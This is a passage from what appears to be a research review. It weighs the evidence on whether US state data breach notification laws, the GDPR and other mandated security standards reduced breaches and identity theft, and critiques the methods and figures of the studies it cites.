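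The four findings in the table are also not independent, because they all use complaints to the FTC and draw on the same wave of state laws. They show that the result does not depend on one team's choices, but they can't rule out a flaw in the complaints data that affects every study.

### Individual firms

Research that follows firms instead of states has found more favourable results. It also uses difference-in-differences over the staggered state laws, but compares firms that had come under a law with firms that had not. Firms had significantly fewer breaches once a law applied to them, with declines in both internal failures and outside attacks. The decline was larger among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, faced stricter privacy rules, or held more of their value in digital and intangible assets.

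This finding deserves some weight. Notification laws increase the number of recorded breaches, so the study found a fall despite a bias in the other direction. The firms with the most to lose from a public breach also reacted most, as one would expect if the duty to disclose caused the change. But it is harder to tell which firms a law affected than which states, because a company based in a state without a law may have been notifying Californians since 2003. Statistical significance also shows only that the fall was probably not zero, not how large it was.

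### Individual provisions

Kesari argues that asking whether notification laws work is too crude, because the laws differ. Kesari therefore estimates the effect of each provision separately, using FTC complaints from 2000 to 2020 and synthetic controls for states that adopted the laws at different times. Sullivan and Maniff asked a similar question in 2016, using an ordinary regression on data up to 2015. The table compares Kesari's estimates with the direction of Sullivan and Maniff's findings, as Kesari reports it.

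| Provision | Change in complaints, Kesari | Complaints in Sullivan and Maniff |
|---|---|---|
| Basic notice to the people affected | −5.6% | Not compared |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% | Lower |
| Notice to credit agencies | −7.7% | Lower |
| A fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% | Higher |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% | Lower |
| Notice when a thief takes encrypted data with its key | −11.5% | Higher, for encryption rules |
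| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% | Lower |

The two studies agree on the direction of the effect for notice to regulators, notice to credit agencies and the right to sue, but find opposite effects for the other three provisions. Kesari attributes the conflict to the longer period and the choice of method, which is probably right. Even so, readers would have drafted opposite clauses on low-risk breaches depending on which article they trusted.

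Kesari's percentages are also less precise than they look. The summary of results gives no standard errors or confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether 9.6% differs reliably from 5.6%, or whether either differs reliably from zero. Results for individual states vary widely, with some rising and some falling under almost every provision. Of the seven provisions, time limits have the worst average match between the real and synthetic states, so the 9.3% is one of the least reliable figures in the table.

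States also tend to adopt these provisions together. Arizona's statute, for example, requires a firm that must notify more than a thousand people to tell both the attorney general and the three largest credit agencies. An estimate of one duty's effect will include some of the other's, and if a state's first law included the provision, the estimate will also include the effect of basic notice. Adding up the percentages therefore doesn't show that a law with every provision would cut identity theft by 40%.

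The rise in complaints after laws without a low-risk exemption may reflect more letters prompting more people to complain, rather than more identity theft, though Kesari doubts this. Alternatively, people who receive many letters about harmless incidents may stop reading them. Neither study can separate the two explanations, because both observe only complaints. Kesari's estimate that removing the exemption would cost $345 million nationally is also wrong. It values each avoided or added case at $6,900, mostly for 200 hours of the victim's time. By the same method, the estimated rise of 5.15 complaints per 100,000 people gives $117 million.

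Vaaler and Greenwood tested several of the same provisions, including notice to the attorney general, against breach counts and found no significant fall. This is consistent with the lower number of complaints, because a regulator who receives notices makes more breaches public, so the count can go up while the harm goes down. Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did no better than others, but they defined stricter laws as those with a low threshold for notice, coverage of all kinds of organisation and a right to sue. They did not test notice to regulators.

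Notice to a regulator therefore has the most support of any provision, from two studies that use different methods but share a data source. I think this evidence is suggestive about the direction of the effect but weak support for the 10% figure. Kesari also admits that the method cannot show why such notice would help. The regulator might punish careless firms, warn the public faster or pass the information to people who can act on it.

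### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because they concern different outcomes. A law that worked only by warning customers would reduce identity theft somewhat with no visible change in breaches, which is the pattern in the state data.

It also matters whether a study looks at companies or at whole states. Romanosky and colleagues tabulated 773 breaches at American organisations between 2002 and 2007. Businesses accounted for 32% of them, schools and universities for 32%, government for 26% and medicine for 10%. A state's total therefore includes breaches at tax offices and public universities, which don't risk losing customers in the way companies do. If notification changed only the conduct of companies, a study of companies could find a clear fall while the state totals barely changed.

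The least visible difference between the two main studies is in their dates. A difference-in-differences study needs a date for when each state came under a law, and for four states the studies' dates are at least four years apart.

| State | First year of the law in Romanosky and colleagues | First year in Vaaler and Greenwood |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2005 | 2009 |
| Connecticut | 2006 | 2012 |
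| Vermont | 2007 | 2012 |
| Florida | 2005 | 2014 |

The likely reason is that states replace or renumber their statutes, and the later dates belong to the versions now in force. If the earlier dates are right, Vaaler and Greenwood treated Florida as a state without a law for nine years in which its firms already had to notify people. Across the four states, this would affect 24 state-years, about a sixth of the roughly 140 that Vaaler and Greenwood count as having no law. Because the comparison group is so small, such an error matters, and it would usually pull the estimated effect towards zero. Kesari also describes Texas and Florida as late adopters whose complaints rose after their laws, so the same doubt applies to that finding.

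The FTC's complaints database pools reports from many agencies, but Kesari notes that the attorneys general and consumer agencies of only 25 states contribute directly. Identity theft probably looks more common in those states than it is. The regressions and synthetic controls allow for a lasting difference between states, but a state that began contributing at about the time it changed its law would appear to have a surge in identity theft.

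### How large an effect is credible

The best estimate is that basic notice laws reduced identity-theft complaints by 3% to 6%. They may have had no effect, especially in states that adopted them later. A fall of more than 10% is unlikely, since none of the three published or recalculated intervals extends that far. Romanosky et al. and Kesari both estimate about 14,000 fewer complaints a year nationwide.

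The state data rule out only a dramatic change in the number of recorded breaches, and they don't show whether the true number changed. Given the firm-level finding, the laws more likely than not reduced breaches among companies. Nobody has shown by how much, and the figures on lost records are too erratic to help.

These numbers all measure the effect of adding one more state's law. The combined effect of the fifty laws could be larger, because national companies may have responded to California's law before other states passed theirs.

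## How firms responded to having to disclose

Notification laws require firms to disclose breaches but not to protect their data, so they can improve security only if firms want to avoid the cost of disclosure. Researchers who have tried to measure that cost have mostly found it to be small or short-lived. Firms improved their security somewhat after the laws passed, and the clearest improvement came from a clause that let them avoid notifying anyone.

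### Why disclosure might make a firm spend more

In the usual theory, disclosure laws make firms invest in security because they fear losing customers who learn of a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, call this the primary mechanism of the laws and treat the threat of lawsuits as the second. A falling share price would be another penalty. Romanosky and Acquisti, in *Privacy Costs and Personal Data Protection*, discuss disclosure alongside rules that apply before a breach and liability for the harm afterwards.

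A hypothetical example shows how large the penalty from disclosure must be to change a firm's decision. Suppose a breach would cost a shop $2 million in repairs and staff time, and would cost its customers $8 million that the shop doesn't have to pay. A security measure costing $50,000 a year would lower the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point. The measure would be worth $100,000 a year to the shop and its customers combined (1% of $10 million) but only $20,000 to the shop, which wouldn't buy it. If disclosing a breach would cost the shop another $4 million in lost sales, the measure would save it $60,000 a year and be worth buying. If disclosure would cost only $1 million, the measure would save $30,000 and the shop still wouldn't buy it.

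A disclosure law gives firms a new reason to improve security only if the disclosure itself hurts them. An attack that shuts down a factory is expensive whether or not anyone hears of it, so the owner has a reason to improve security even without a law. Most of the research compares firms that had a publicly known breach with firms that had none. It therefore measures the cost of the breach and the cost of the publicity together, and overstates what a disclosure law adds.

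### Customers mostly stayed

In 2014 thieves stole 56 million payment card numbers from Home Depot, a US home-improvement retailer. Brian Krebs, an independent journalist, revealed the breach on 2 September. Hydari and colleagues obtained the debit-card payments that one large bank had processed at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks, about half of them before the news. The breach affected every store, so they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 farther away. They reasoned that angry customers could easily switch only if there was a Lowe's nearby.

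The study found no difference. The estimated effect on sales was 0.00 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.09, which is compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. The estimate therefore can't rule out a 10% loss of sales, which would hurt any retailer. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Changing the three-mile limit to anything between one and six miles had little effect on the results.

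The comparison shows only whether stores near a Lowe's lost more than other stores did. If customers everywhere had put off new kitchens and cut their spending by 5%, the estimate would still be zero, and more data wouldn't change that. However, Home Depot doesn't seem to have feared losing customers. Its press release of 18 September warned investors about the costs of liabilities, litigation and repairs but did not mention lost sales.

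Other studies do find that customers react, but only temporarily. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* covers several breaches in India. After one at a food-delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash, but the gap had closed three months later. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had weaker effects. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* examines a hospitality company that exposed more than 380 million customer records. Its revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

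Some customers leave after a breach if they have somewhere else to go. *Breached and Denied* (Pang and Vance, 2025) describes a study of a breach at the University of Washington Medical Center. Affected patients visited the hospital less afterward, and the decline was larger among those who had other sources of care. Overall, the evidence suggests that a breach costs a firm some sales for two or three months, which is a weak reason to spend money on security every year.

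### Investors and company accounts

Studies disagree about whether cyber attacks lower share prices. Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore (2026) review this literature in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* Early studies found falls of 2.7% within a day and 4.7% over three days. Later ones found losses of 15% to 18% after a year, no significant change, or gains. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target lost considerable market value early in 2014 but had regained it by the end of that year, according to Pang and Vance.

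Share prices reflect what investors expect rather than what a breach ends up costing, so Mutallimov and colleagues looked at companies' quarterly accounts instead. They matched the listed American companies hit in 338 attacks between 2014 and 2025 with similar companies in the same industries that had not been attacked, and followed both groups for a year. They treated data breaches separately from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment.

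After a data breach, a company's total liabilities were about 7% higher than expected in the same quarter and about 14% higher three quarters later (interval 6% to 23%). Its assets also rose, which Mutallimov and colleagues interpret as companies raising money to repair and upgrade their systems. They found no lasting fall in operating income after a breach. After a ransomware attack, they found no sustained change in liabilities but a significant fall in operating income in the third and fourth quarters.

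The finding on income after data breaches is weak because the study could easily have missed a halving of profits. A fall that large would change the measure that Mutallimov and colleagues use by about 0.7, and their standard errors for breached companies are between 1.6 and 1.8. The rise in liabilities is better evidence that breaches are costly to companies. But part of that cost is for fixing the systems, which a company might have to pay for even if it had no duty to disclose. The fall in income after ransomware is even weaker evidence about disclosure, since an interrupted business loses money whether or not it discloses the attack.

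Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that state data breach disclosure laws reduced the risk to shareholders because managers took real steps to protect their companies. Their study is more relevant to how firms responded than a study of breached firms, because deterrence should show up in companies that haven't had a breach. It also suggests that managers may fear the consequences of disclosure more than past customer losses would justify.

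Investors cannot see a company's security directly. Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2026) summarises a study of 485 breach announcements in which investors relied on visible signs, such as news coverage of new technology or a recognised security certificate. A company can get some credit from investors by acquiring the certificate, even if its security does not improve much.

### Lawsuits and provable harm

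Customers who stay with a breached firm might still sue it. In American federal courts, however, plaintiffs must first show that they have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. People whose data has been stolen but not yet used may be unable to do so. Whether a risk of future loss is enough remains one of the most contested questions in breach litigation, according to Kheyfets and Reinke (2026) in *Legal and Economic Analysis of "Risk of Future Economic Harm" Theories*. Reinke defends companies against such suits. The hotel company Marriott argued that the suit over its 2018 breach, which affected more than 130 million people, should not proceed because nobody could demonstrate economic harm.

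Pang and Vance tried to measure that harm. In 2012 attackers broke into South Carolina's tax agency and copied the records of 3.8 million taxpayers, 1.9 million dependants and 700,000 businesses. The breach affected almost everyone in the state who had paid its taxes since 1998, but not most people across the border. A stolen identity could lead a lender to refuse the victim a loan, because the thief's unpaid debts damage the victim's credit score. Pang and Vance compared about 1.6 million applications for loans to refinance or improve a home, made between 2007 and 2017 in counties along South Carolina's borders with Georgia and North Carolina.

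After the breach, the value of the loans that lenders refused in South Carolina rose by 22%, or $179 per resident per year, relative to the neighbouring states. The chance of an application being refused rose by about 0.6 percentage points overall, but by about 4 points for Black applicants and nearly 3 points for Hispanic applicants. Pang and Vance suggest several reasons for the difference, including lower initial credit scores, less access to the internet and worse treatment by banks when people dispute a fraudulent debt.

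These results are suggestive, but there are good reasons to doubt the 22%:

- Refusals rose by only 0.36 per thousand residents. For the two figures to fit together, each extra refused loan would have to be worth about $500,000, unless lenders also began to refuse larger loans than before. Either would be odd as a result of identity theft.
- The gap in refused lending between South Carolina and its neighbours had already grown by about $130 per resident between 2009 and 2011, before the breach, although the estimates for single years are imprecise.
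- Only one state had the breach, so any other change in South Carolina's mortgage market after 2012 would look like an effect of it. Pang and Vance checked for several, including new mortgage laws, and their result survived.

An earlier study of the same breach found that many residents signed up for credit monitoring but stopped within a year, and that their use of credit barely changed.

Even if the estimate is right, it would help a plaintiff only a little. The $179 is the value of refused loans, not the amount that anyone lost. A state average also doesn't show whether lenders refused a particular plaintiff because of the breach, which a court needs to know. Harm of this kind can therefore be real and widespread without costing the breached organisation anything. In this case the organisation was also a tax agency, which taxpayers cannot leave.

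### What firms changed

The best direct evidence on firms' conduct comes from web servers, the software that delivers a company's website to visitors. A server normally announces its version, which shows how up to date its security fixes are. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, collected these announcements for 213,810 American companies from the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of websites. The study measures the software's age in months since its release.

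To isolate the effect of California's 2003 law, Murciano-Goroff used a much smaller group, about 14,000 to 15,000 companies that ran Apache, the most popular server software. Most were businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, shops and clinics. That is a sensible choice, because national firms must follow every state's law, while a restaurant in Ohio is unlikely to hold Californians' data. The law left California companies with software about a third to half a month newer (1.7% to 2.7%) than they would otherwise have had. The effect was larger for companies with more than 250 employees, at about 1.3 to 1.6 months (6.6% to 7.9%). There was no detectable effect among users of Microsoft's server, but that server reports only its major version, so the data would miss most security updates.

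These figures are probably less precise than reported, because only one state had a law during the period. The direction of the effect is plausible, since the companies with most to lose responded most, as they did in the firm-level research on breaches, but the effect is tiny. Murciano-Goroff also found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicly known hack. Software twice as old went with odds about 12% higher. Murciano-Goroff describes each extra month as raising the odds by 18.5%, which is wrong because the regression uses the logarithm of age. On the 12% estimate, making software 2.7% newer would lower the odds of a hack by less than half a percent, and the larger companies' response would lower them by about 1.4%. This may not be the law's whole effect, since companies may have made other improvements that a web server doesn't reveal.

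Many companies updated Apache in July 2002, when its developers announced a serious flaw. The average age of the software dropped so abruptly that Murciano-Goroff left out the earlier period when estimating the disclosure law's effect. News of a specific flaw and a free fix seems to have changed companies' behaviour more than the prospect of embarrassment did.

### Hospitals and the encryption exemption

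Thaw's view that exempting encrypted data from notification works as an instruction to encrypt has good support. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. They separated states that exempted all encrypted data from states with no exemption or a limited one, such as one that didn't apply if the thief also had the key. Some states' notification laws didn't cover hospitals, which provided a useful check.

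| State law | Hospitals using encryption before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers hospitals, exempts all encrypted data | 38% | 52% | 13 |
| Covers hospitals, no full exemption | 50% | 54% | 4 |
| Leaves hospitals out, exempts all encrypted data | 47% | 54% | 8 |
| Leaves hospitals out, no full exemption | 50% | 58% | 7 |

(The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.) Encryption spread fastest where the exemption applied to hospitals, and the exemption made no difference where hospitals were outside the law. This is consistent with the exemption having caused the increase, although the hospitals in the first row also started from a lower level and had more room to catch up. The duty to notify doesn't seem to have encouraged encryption by itself, because encryption spread no faster in the second row than in the states that left hospitals out.

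Hospitals that adopted encryption had more publicised data losses than those that did not. About 1.9% of hospitals had a publicised loss each year, and those with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one, after allowing for size, finances and other software. When Miller and Tucker counted only the encryption that the exemptions had prompted, the increase was 1.5 percentage points. The extra losses came from missing equipment and fraud by insiders.

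Encryption doesn't stop an employee who is allowed to read the files from selling them. Staff may also take less care of a laptop they believe is safe. In 2006 a thief took a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car in Detroit. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Miller and Tucker also suggest that hospitals that encrypt to qualify for a legal exemption may do it less thoroughly than those that want to protect their data. They call the explanation about careless staff speculative, and they lack the data on training and access controls needed to test any of these ideas.

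These results don't show that encryption makes patients less safe. An increase of 1.5 percentage points on a base of 1.9% is implausibly large for the effect of buying software, and hospitals with more electronic records may both encrypt more and lose more data. The survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much of its data was encrypted. The study also counts a lost laptop as a loss even if nobody could read its data, so encryption could have prevented much harm without lowering the count. Hospitals' response to the clause itself is fairly clear, though. The federal rule for health data now has a similar exemption, according to *Encrypt Your Devices or Face HIPAA Penalties*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Hart, but it covers only encryption that meets the health department's specifications.

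### Who can act on a disclosure

Disclosure changes a firm's conduct only as much as the people who receive the information can punish the firm or help the victims. Customers are badly placed to do either. Hydari and colleagues point out that shoppers can't observe a company's security before they buy, and that learning of one breach barely changes their estimate of the risk of another. Firms also write the breach notices that customers receive. Bisogni analysed 445 notices from 2014 in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* and called for stricter rules on their content to stop firms playing down the danger, and for notices to give the dates of the breach and its discovery.

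Banks have more power and a better reason to use it. Under American law, a card issuer that wants a customer to pay a disputed credit-card charge must prove that the customer authorised it. Hydari and colleagues argue that such laws gave banks and card networks the incentive to create PCI DSS and impose it on shops. British banks around 1994, by contrast, could insist that their systems were infallible and blame the customer. According to the security researcher Ross Anderson, whom Hydari and colleagues cite, those banks spent more on security than American banks and got worse results, because they were spending to show that they had been diligent. The comparison is old and covers only one industry, but it suggests that a firm's reason for spending on security matters as well as the amount.

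Regulators can also act on a notice, which may be why Kesari found a larger fall in identity theft where firms had to notify a regulator. Kesari suggests enrolling victims in identity-theft protection automatically, so that they benefit even if they don't read or act on a letter. A law that only requires firms to publish information, and gives nobody the means to act on it, would probably produce changes closer to the third of a month that Murciano-Goroff measured.

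## Did mandated security standards reduce breaches?

Some mandated security standards probably reduced breaches, but the evidence is thinner than it is for notification laws. Few standards spread state by state as those laws did, so researchers have compared years, industries or countries. The most favourable results, for the GDPR and New York's Part 500, are not firm.

### Four American interventions

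*What Work?* (Grindal, 2021) examined four attempts to improve security: Massachusetts's requirement that businesses holding its residents' personal data have a written security programme, HITECH's stronger rules for health data, the FTC's lawsuit against the hotel company Wyndham over its weak security, and Part 500, New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms. For each one, Grindal fitted separate trend lines to the number of breaches that firms had to report to state governments before and after the intervention, allowing for phased deadlines and changes in reporting duties. Only Part 500 showed an effect, a fall of about 27 breaches in the following year.

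Grindal's abstract gives neither the usual number of breaches nor a confidence interval, so it doesn't show whether a drop of 27 is large. If breaches strike firms independently and at random, a drop of 27 from one year to the next is larger than chance would usually produce only when the first year had fewer than about 110 breaches. From 300, it would be a 9% drop and well within ordinary variation. Real counts vary more than independent breaches would, because a single software flaw can expose many firms in the same month. But Grindal's regression uses several years of data and can detect smaller changes than a comparison of two years.

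One positive result in four tests is weaker evidence than the same result from a single test. If none of the four interventions had any effect, and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19%. About half of these would be spurious rises, so the chance of at least one spurious fall would be about 10%. Luck is therefore an unlikely but plausible explanation for the New York result.

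The timing also makes it harder to credit the rule with the fall. New York phased in the requirements over two years, with the last deadline on 1 March 2019 (McGinn, Rivera and Shreve, *3 key areas where the NYDFS ups the ante on cybersecurity*, 2019). If the fall came in the year after the rule first took effect in March 2017, it came before firms had to meet all the requirements. Firms may have acted early, since the department's first proposal, published in September 2016, alarmed the financial industry (Kosseff, *New York's Financial Cybersecurity Regulation*). But many of the same banks have European customers and were preparing for the GDPR at the time. A time series with no comparison group can't separate the effect of the New York rule from the effect of preparing for the GDPR.

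The three null results don't show that the other interventions failed. HITECH is the hardest to judge because it was meant to reduce breaches at health organisations but also made them report more breaches. The Wyndham case could reduce breaches at other companies only if they paid attention to it. Some did learn from earlier FTC cases. The security chief of a large technology company told Thaw that the TJX case gave the company practices to avoid and test for that it might not otherwise have thought about. But Thaw left FTC enforcement out of the statistical analysis because most firms had hardly noticed it until the late 2000s.

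### Regulated industries against the rest

Dinerman (2024), in *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, compared publicly traded financial companies with companies in industries without security regulation, using data from 2005 to 2020. The likelihood and severity of breaches differed significantly between the groups. Dinerman concludes that the findings support regulation, "with some caveats", which implies that the financial companies did better, but the abstract does not give the direction or size of the difference.

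The bigger difficulty is that Dinerman's difference-in-differences method needs data from before the rule, and the study has none. The banking agencies' guidelines took effect in 2001 and the FTC's Safeguards Rule in 2003, before the data begin. A change in the gap between finance and other industries after 2005 could reflect stricter supervision of banks, but it could equally reflect thieves turning to retailers. If the gap was there all along, it could come from any lasting difference between the industries, such as banks' liability for card fraud. The study is weak evidence that the rule itself had any effect. The FTC's 2021 amendments would make a better test, because breach data exist for many years before them.

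Thaw also compared industries, but asked whether two kinds of rule work better together. Thaw used 2,107 American breaches from 2000 to 2010, taken from DataLossDB, a list of publicly known breaches that volunteers compiled mainly from news reports and public-records requests. Of these, 810 were at health and financial organisations, which had management-based rules before the notification laws spread. The other 1,297 were at organisations with no earlier security rule. Once the notification laws arrived, the health and financial organisations were under both kinds of rule, and the others were under notification laws alone.

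Recorded breaches were rare until about the summer of 2004, rose until the summer of 2008 and then declined. Thaw attributes the rise to firms learning that they had to report, and assumes that by 2008 nearly all of them knew and complied. On that assumption, the decline reflects a real fall in breaches, and comparing the two groups' trends shows which rules worked better. Thaw concludes that the combination was substantially more effective than either kind of rule alone.

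That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about 2008. The decline began as the financial crisis was reducing business activity, and a list that relies on volunteers can shrink because they lose interest. Thaw also counts health organisations as regulated from 2003, although most did not have to comply with the HIPAA security rule until April 2005, and they account for 456 of the first group's 810 breaches. The comparison with management-based rules alone has the weakest support, because health and financial firms were subject to those rules alone only before the notification laws reached them, when hardly any breaches became public.

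One bias runs the other way, because HITECH made health breaches much more visible from 2009, which should have made the regulated group look worse. Thaw's interviews also suggest why combining notification laws with security standards might help. Security officers said notification laws made their companies rely less on technical staff, while the health and financial rules made them rely more. A company that concentrates on encrypting whatever a notification law covers may neglect its other weaknesses, and a duty to assess its own risks gives it a reason to look for them. Thaw (2015), in *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, therefore recommends making any disclosure law part of a broader security framework. The idea is sensible, but the breach counts give it only modest support.

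### Stolen data after the GDPR

*The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) counts stolen datasets posted online instead of relying on firms' reports. It uses 4,394 datasets that appeared between January 2017 and November 2023, most of them with data from a single organisation. SpyCloud, a security company, collected them from criminal markets and messaging channels. Where the country of origin was unclear, Frailey used the organisation's headquarters, privacy policy or web server location to decide whether the GDPR applied.

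Frailey then compared EU countries with others, quarter by quarter, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The number of stolen datasets from EU countries fell by about 60% relative to the rest (95% confidence interval 33% to 76%). In the raw counts, the share of datasets from organisations classed as European fell from 28% before the GDPR to 17% afterwards. A simple difference-in-differences on those counts gives a fall of about 45%.

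The finding holds in most of Frailey's checks. The estimated fall is 48% if the data stop in March 2020, before the pandemic, and 56% without Brazil and China, which passed their own privacy laws. Dropping any one EU country makes little difference. Some alternative formulas give much smaller estimates, the lowest a fall of 10%, but Frailey has good reason to distrust them because they are unreliable when most observations are zero, and 73% of the country-quarters had no stolen datasets.

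#### Why the remaining datasets were larger

Frailey estimates that the datasets that still appeared from organisations under the GDPR grew by about 67% (interval roughly 0% to 180%), and explains this with a model in which an attacker breaks in only if the data are worth more than the effort of stealing them. In the model, the GDPR lowers the value of the data, because organisations keep less of it, and raises the effort, because they have to improve their security. The datasets still worth stealing are therefore larger.

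Suppose a small shop's data are worth $1,000 to a thief and cost $800 to steal, while a large retailer's are worth $100,000 and cost $40,000. Both are worth attacking. The GDPR then leads both to hold a quarter less data. The shop had almost no security, so even basic measures double the cost of breaking in. The retailer was already well protected, so its improvements add only a quarter to the cost. Stealing the shop's data would now cost $1,600 and yield $750, while stealing the retailer's would still make a profit of $25,000, so the thief attacks only the retailer. The number of breaches has halved, but the average stolen dataset is worth more than before, even though each organisation holds less data.

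If the GDPR had changed values and costs by the same proportion everywhere, the number of breaches would have fallen without any change in their average value. The growth in size is therefore evidence that small targets dropped out. Frailey also points to a British government survey, in which organisations with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 95% of reported breaches in 2017 and 48% in 2022. A drop that large in five years probably partly reflects changes in who answered the survey.

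The same survey found that by 2019, 96% of large organisations had changed how they operated in response to the GDPR, compared with 62% of small ones. This fits the model less well, because the model holds only if small targets become disproportionately harder or less rewarding to attack, yet they were the least likely to change anything. A first password policy at a small shop may still matter more than a tenth policy at a bank, but Frailey has no data on individual firms' security to test this.

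#### Whether people were safer

Frailey reports no reduction in the total number of stolen records. The estimate is a 41% rise, but the interval runs from a 39% fall to more than a tripling, so the data don't show that the total stayed the same, and it could have fallen substantially. As with lost records in the American studies, a few very large cases dominate the total. The median dataset had about 47,000 records, while the largest had more than 700 million.

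The growth in dataset size doesn't quite explain an unchanged total either. With 60% fewer datasets, the average size would have to grow by about 150% to keep the total constant. The estimated growth is 67% after adjusting for whether the source was a multinational company, and 161%, which would be enough, without that adjustment. Even with a constant total, fewer people could have been exposed if the same people's details appeared repeatedly, but Frailey could not count individuals.

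Several other weaknesses affect the main result:

- SpyCloud began work in 2016, so Frailey has only about a year and a half of data from before the GDPR. The earlier trends look parallel, but over so short a period they could hardly look otherwise.
- Frailey left out large collections of older stolen data because nobody could date their contents. One of them, Cit0Day, combined data from more than 23,000 websites, over five times the number of datasets in the study. If small European breaches increasingly ended up in such collections, they would seem to have disappeared.
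- Thieves don't publish everything they steal. If fear of fines made European firms readier to pay a ransom, fewer datasets would appear online without any fall in break-ins.

None of these obviously explains a fall as large as 60% in the EU alone. UMBC's *Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Market for Stolen Data* (2026) summarises a later version of the study, which reaches almost the same figures. The study is the best evidence that a mandated regime reduced breaches, and it makes a moderate-to-large fall in the number of European datasets on sale more likely than not.

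The GDPR is weaker evidence for security standards as such, because it also restricts what data organisations may collect. Frailey cites an estimate that it led EU firms to store 26% less data than comparable American ones. Having less data to steal may have mattered as much as better defences. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. It studied Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy, which limits how apps track their users but does not require any firm to improve its security. The policy significantly reduced fraud complaints, and the effect was larger in areas where firms with risky data practices were dominant.

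### Whether the required measures work

A standard can fail because firms ignore it or because the measures it requires don't stop attackers. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied whether security measures work. They used an official survey that asked Israeli businesses which of 20 precautions they had taken and whether they had had to handle an attack in the previous year. Of the 993 firms they analysed, 46% had had to handle an attack.

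In a simple comparison, firms with more precautions reported more attacks, probably because many had bought their security after an attack. To get around this problem, Gandal and colleagues used a non-binding directive that Israel's cyber agency issued in 2017, which 39% of the firms said they had fully implemented. The researchers assumed that implementing the directive affected later attacks only by leading firms to take more precautions. On this assumption, six basic measures, including two-factor authentication and prompt software updates, cut the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42% at the riskiest firms, which were large companies using e-commerce and cloud services.

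The estimated reduction is probably exaggerated. Firms that fully implemented the directive had an average of 15.8 precautions, and 42% of them had an incident. The other firms averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49% had an incident. Before adjustment for firms' characteristics, the estimate rests on crediting about one extra precaution with this 7-percentage-point gap, which implies very large effects for several precautions. But a firm that follows 140 pages of government guidance is probably more careful in ways that a list of 20 precautions doesn't capture. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with, as well as successful ones. The direction of the finding is still believable, and basic measures probably help.

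Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme tests the same idea on a larger scale. Since 2014 the government has offered a yearly certificate to organisations that adopt five kinds of technical control, such as firewalls and malware protection, and it requires the certificate for some public contracts. For the basic version, an assessor reviews the organisation's self-assessment, and the "Plus" version adds independent testing. In a survey for Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 35% of current and former certificate holders gave government contracts as their main reason for joining.

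That evaluation did not measure successful attacks, which Pye Tait Consulting considered too rare and too poorly reported. It relied mainly on surveys of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor measure of protection. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage their suppliers, and 57% found it too hard to judge.

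The evaluation also cites a 2015 test in which the controls, properly applied, dealt with 99% of internet-based vulnerabilities. The test did not measure how often certified organisations apply them properly.

The UK government relies on insurance data for its claim that it can "prove" the scheme works. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, organisations with a certificate are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting cites an earlier figure of 80%, based on 2022 claims under the same policy.

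Neither percentage measures the effect of certification. About 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those that choose to certify may already be more careful than the rest. Firms that get free insurance with their certificate may also be less likely to remember to claim than firms that bought it.

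The NCSC also describes a wealth-management company that asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain the Plus certificate and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. Self-selection is less of a problem here because the company asked its whole network, but the figure is one company's count and has no comparison group.

### Card payments and electricity

There seems to be no before-and-after study of breaches under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, even though it is one of the most detailed. The main American breach databases have few records from before it began.

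Researchers have mostly measured compliance with security standards, not whether the standards reduced breaches. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) reports that only 32.4% of organisations fully comply with PCI DSS, the payment card standard. According to Help Net Security's *Weak enforcement keeps PCI DSS compliance low*, the same study puts implementation at about 92% for HIPAA and 87% for the GDPR, and attributes the difference to enforcement. These percentages aren't comparable, because a shop that misses one card requirement counts as non-compliant, while a hospital can implement HIPAA with a plan that it largely wrote for itself.

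A 2011 Ponemon Institute survey found fewer breaches at companies that complied with PCI DSS, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches*. This is very weak evidence that the standard caused the difference, because well-run companies probably find it easier both to comply and to avoid breaches. Minnesota made part of the standard state law (Graves 2008, *Minnesota's PCI Law*), but comparing it with other states would not isolate the standard's effect, because contracts already bound shops everywhere to the same requirement.

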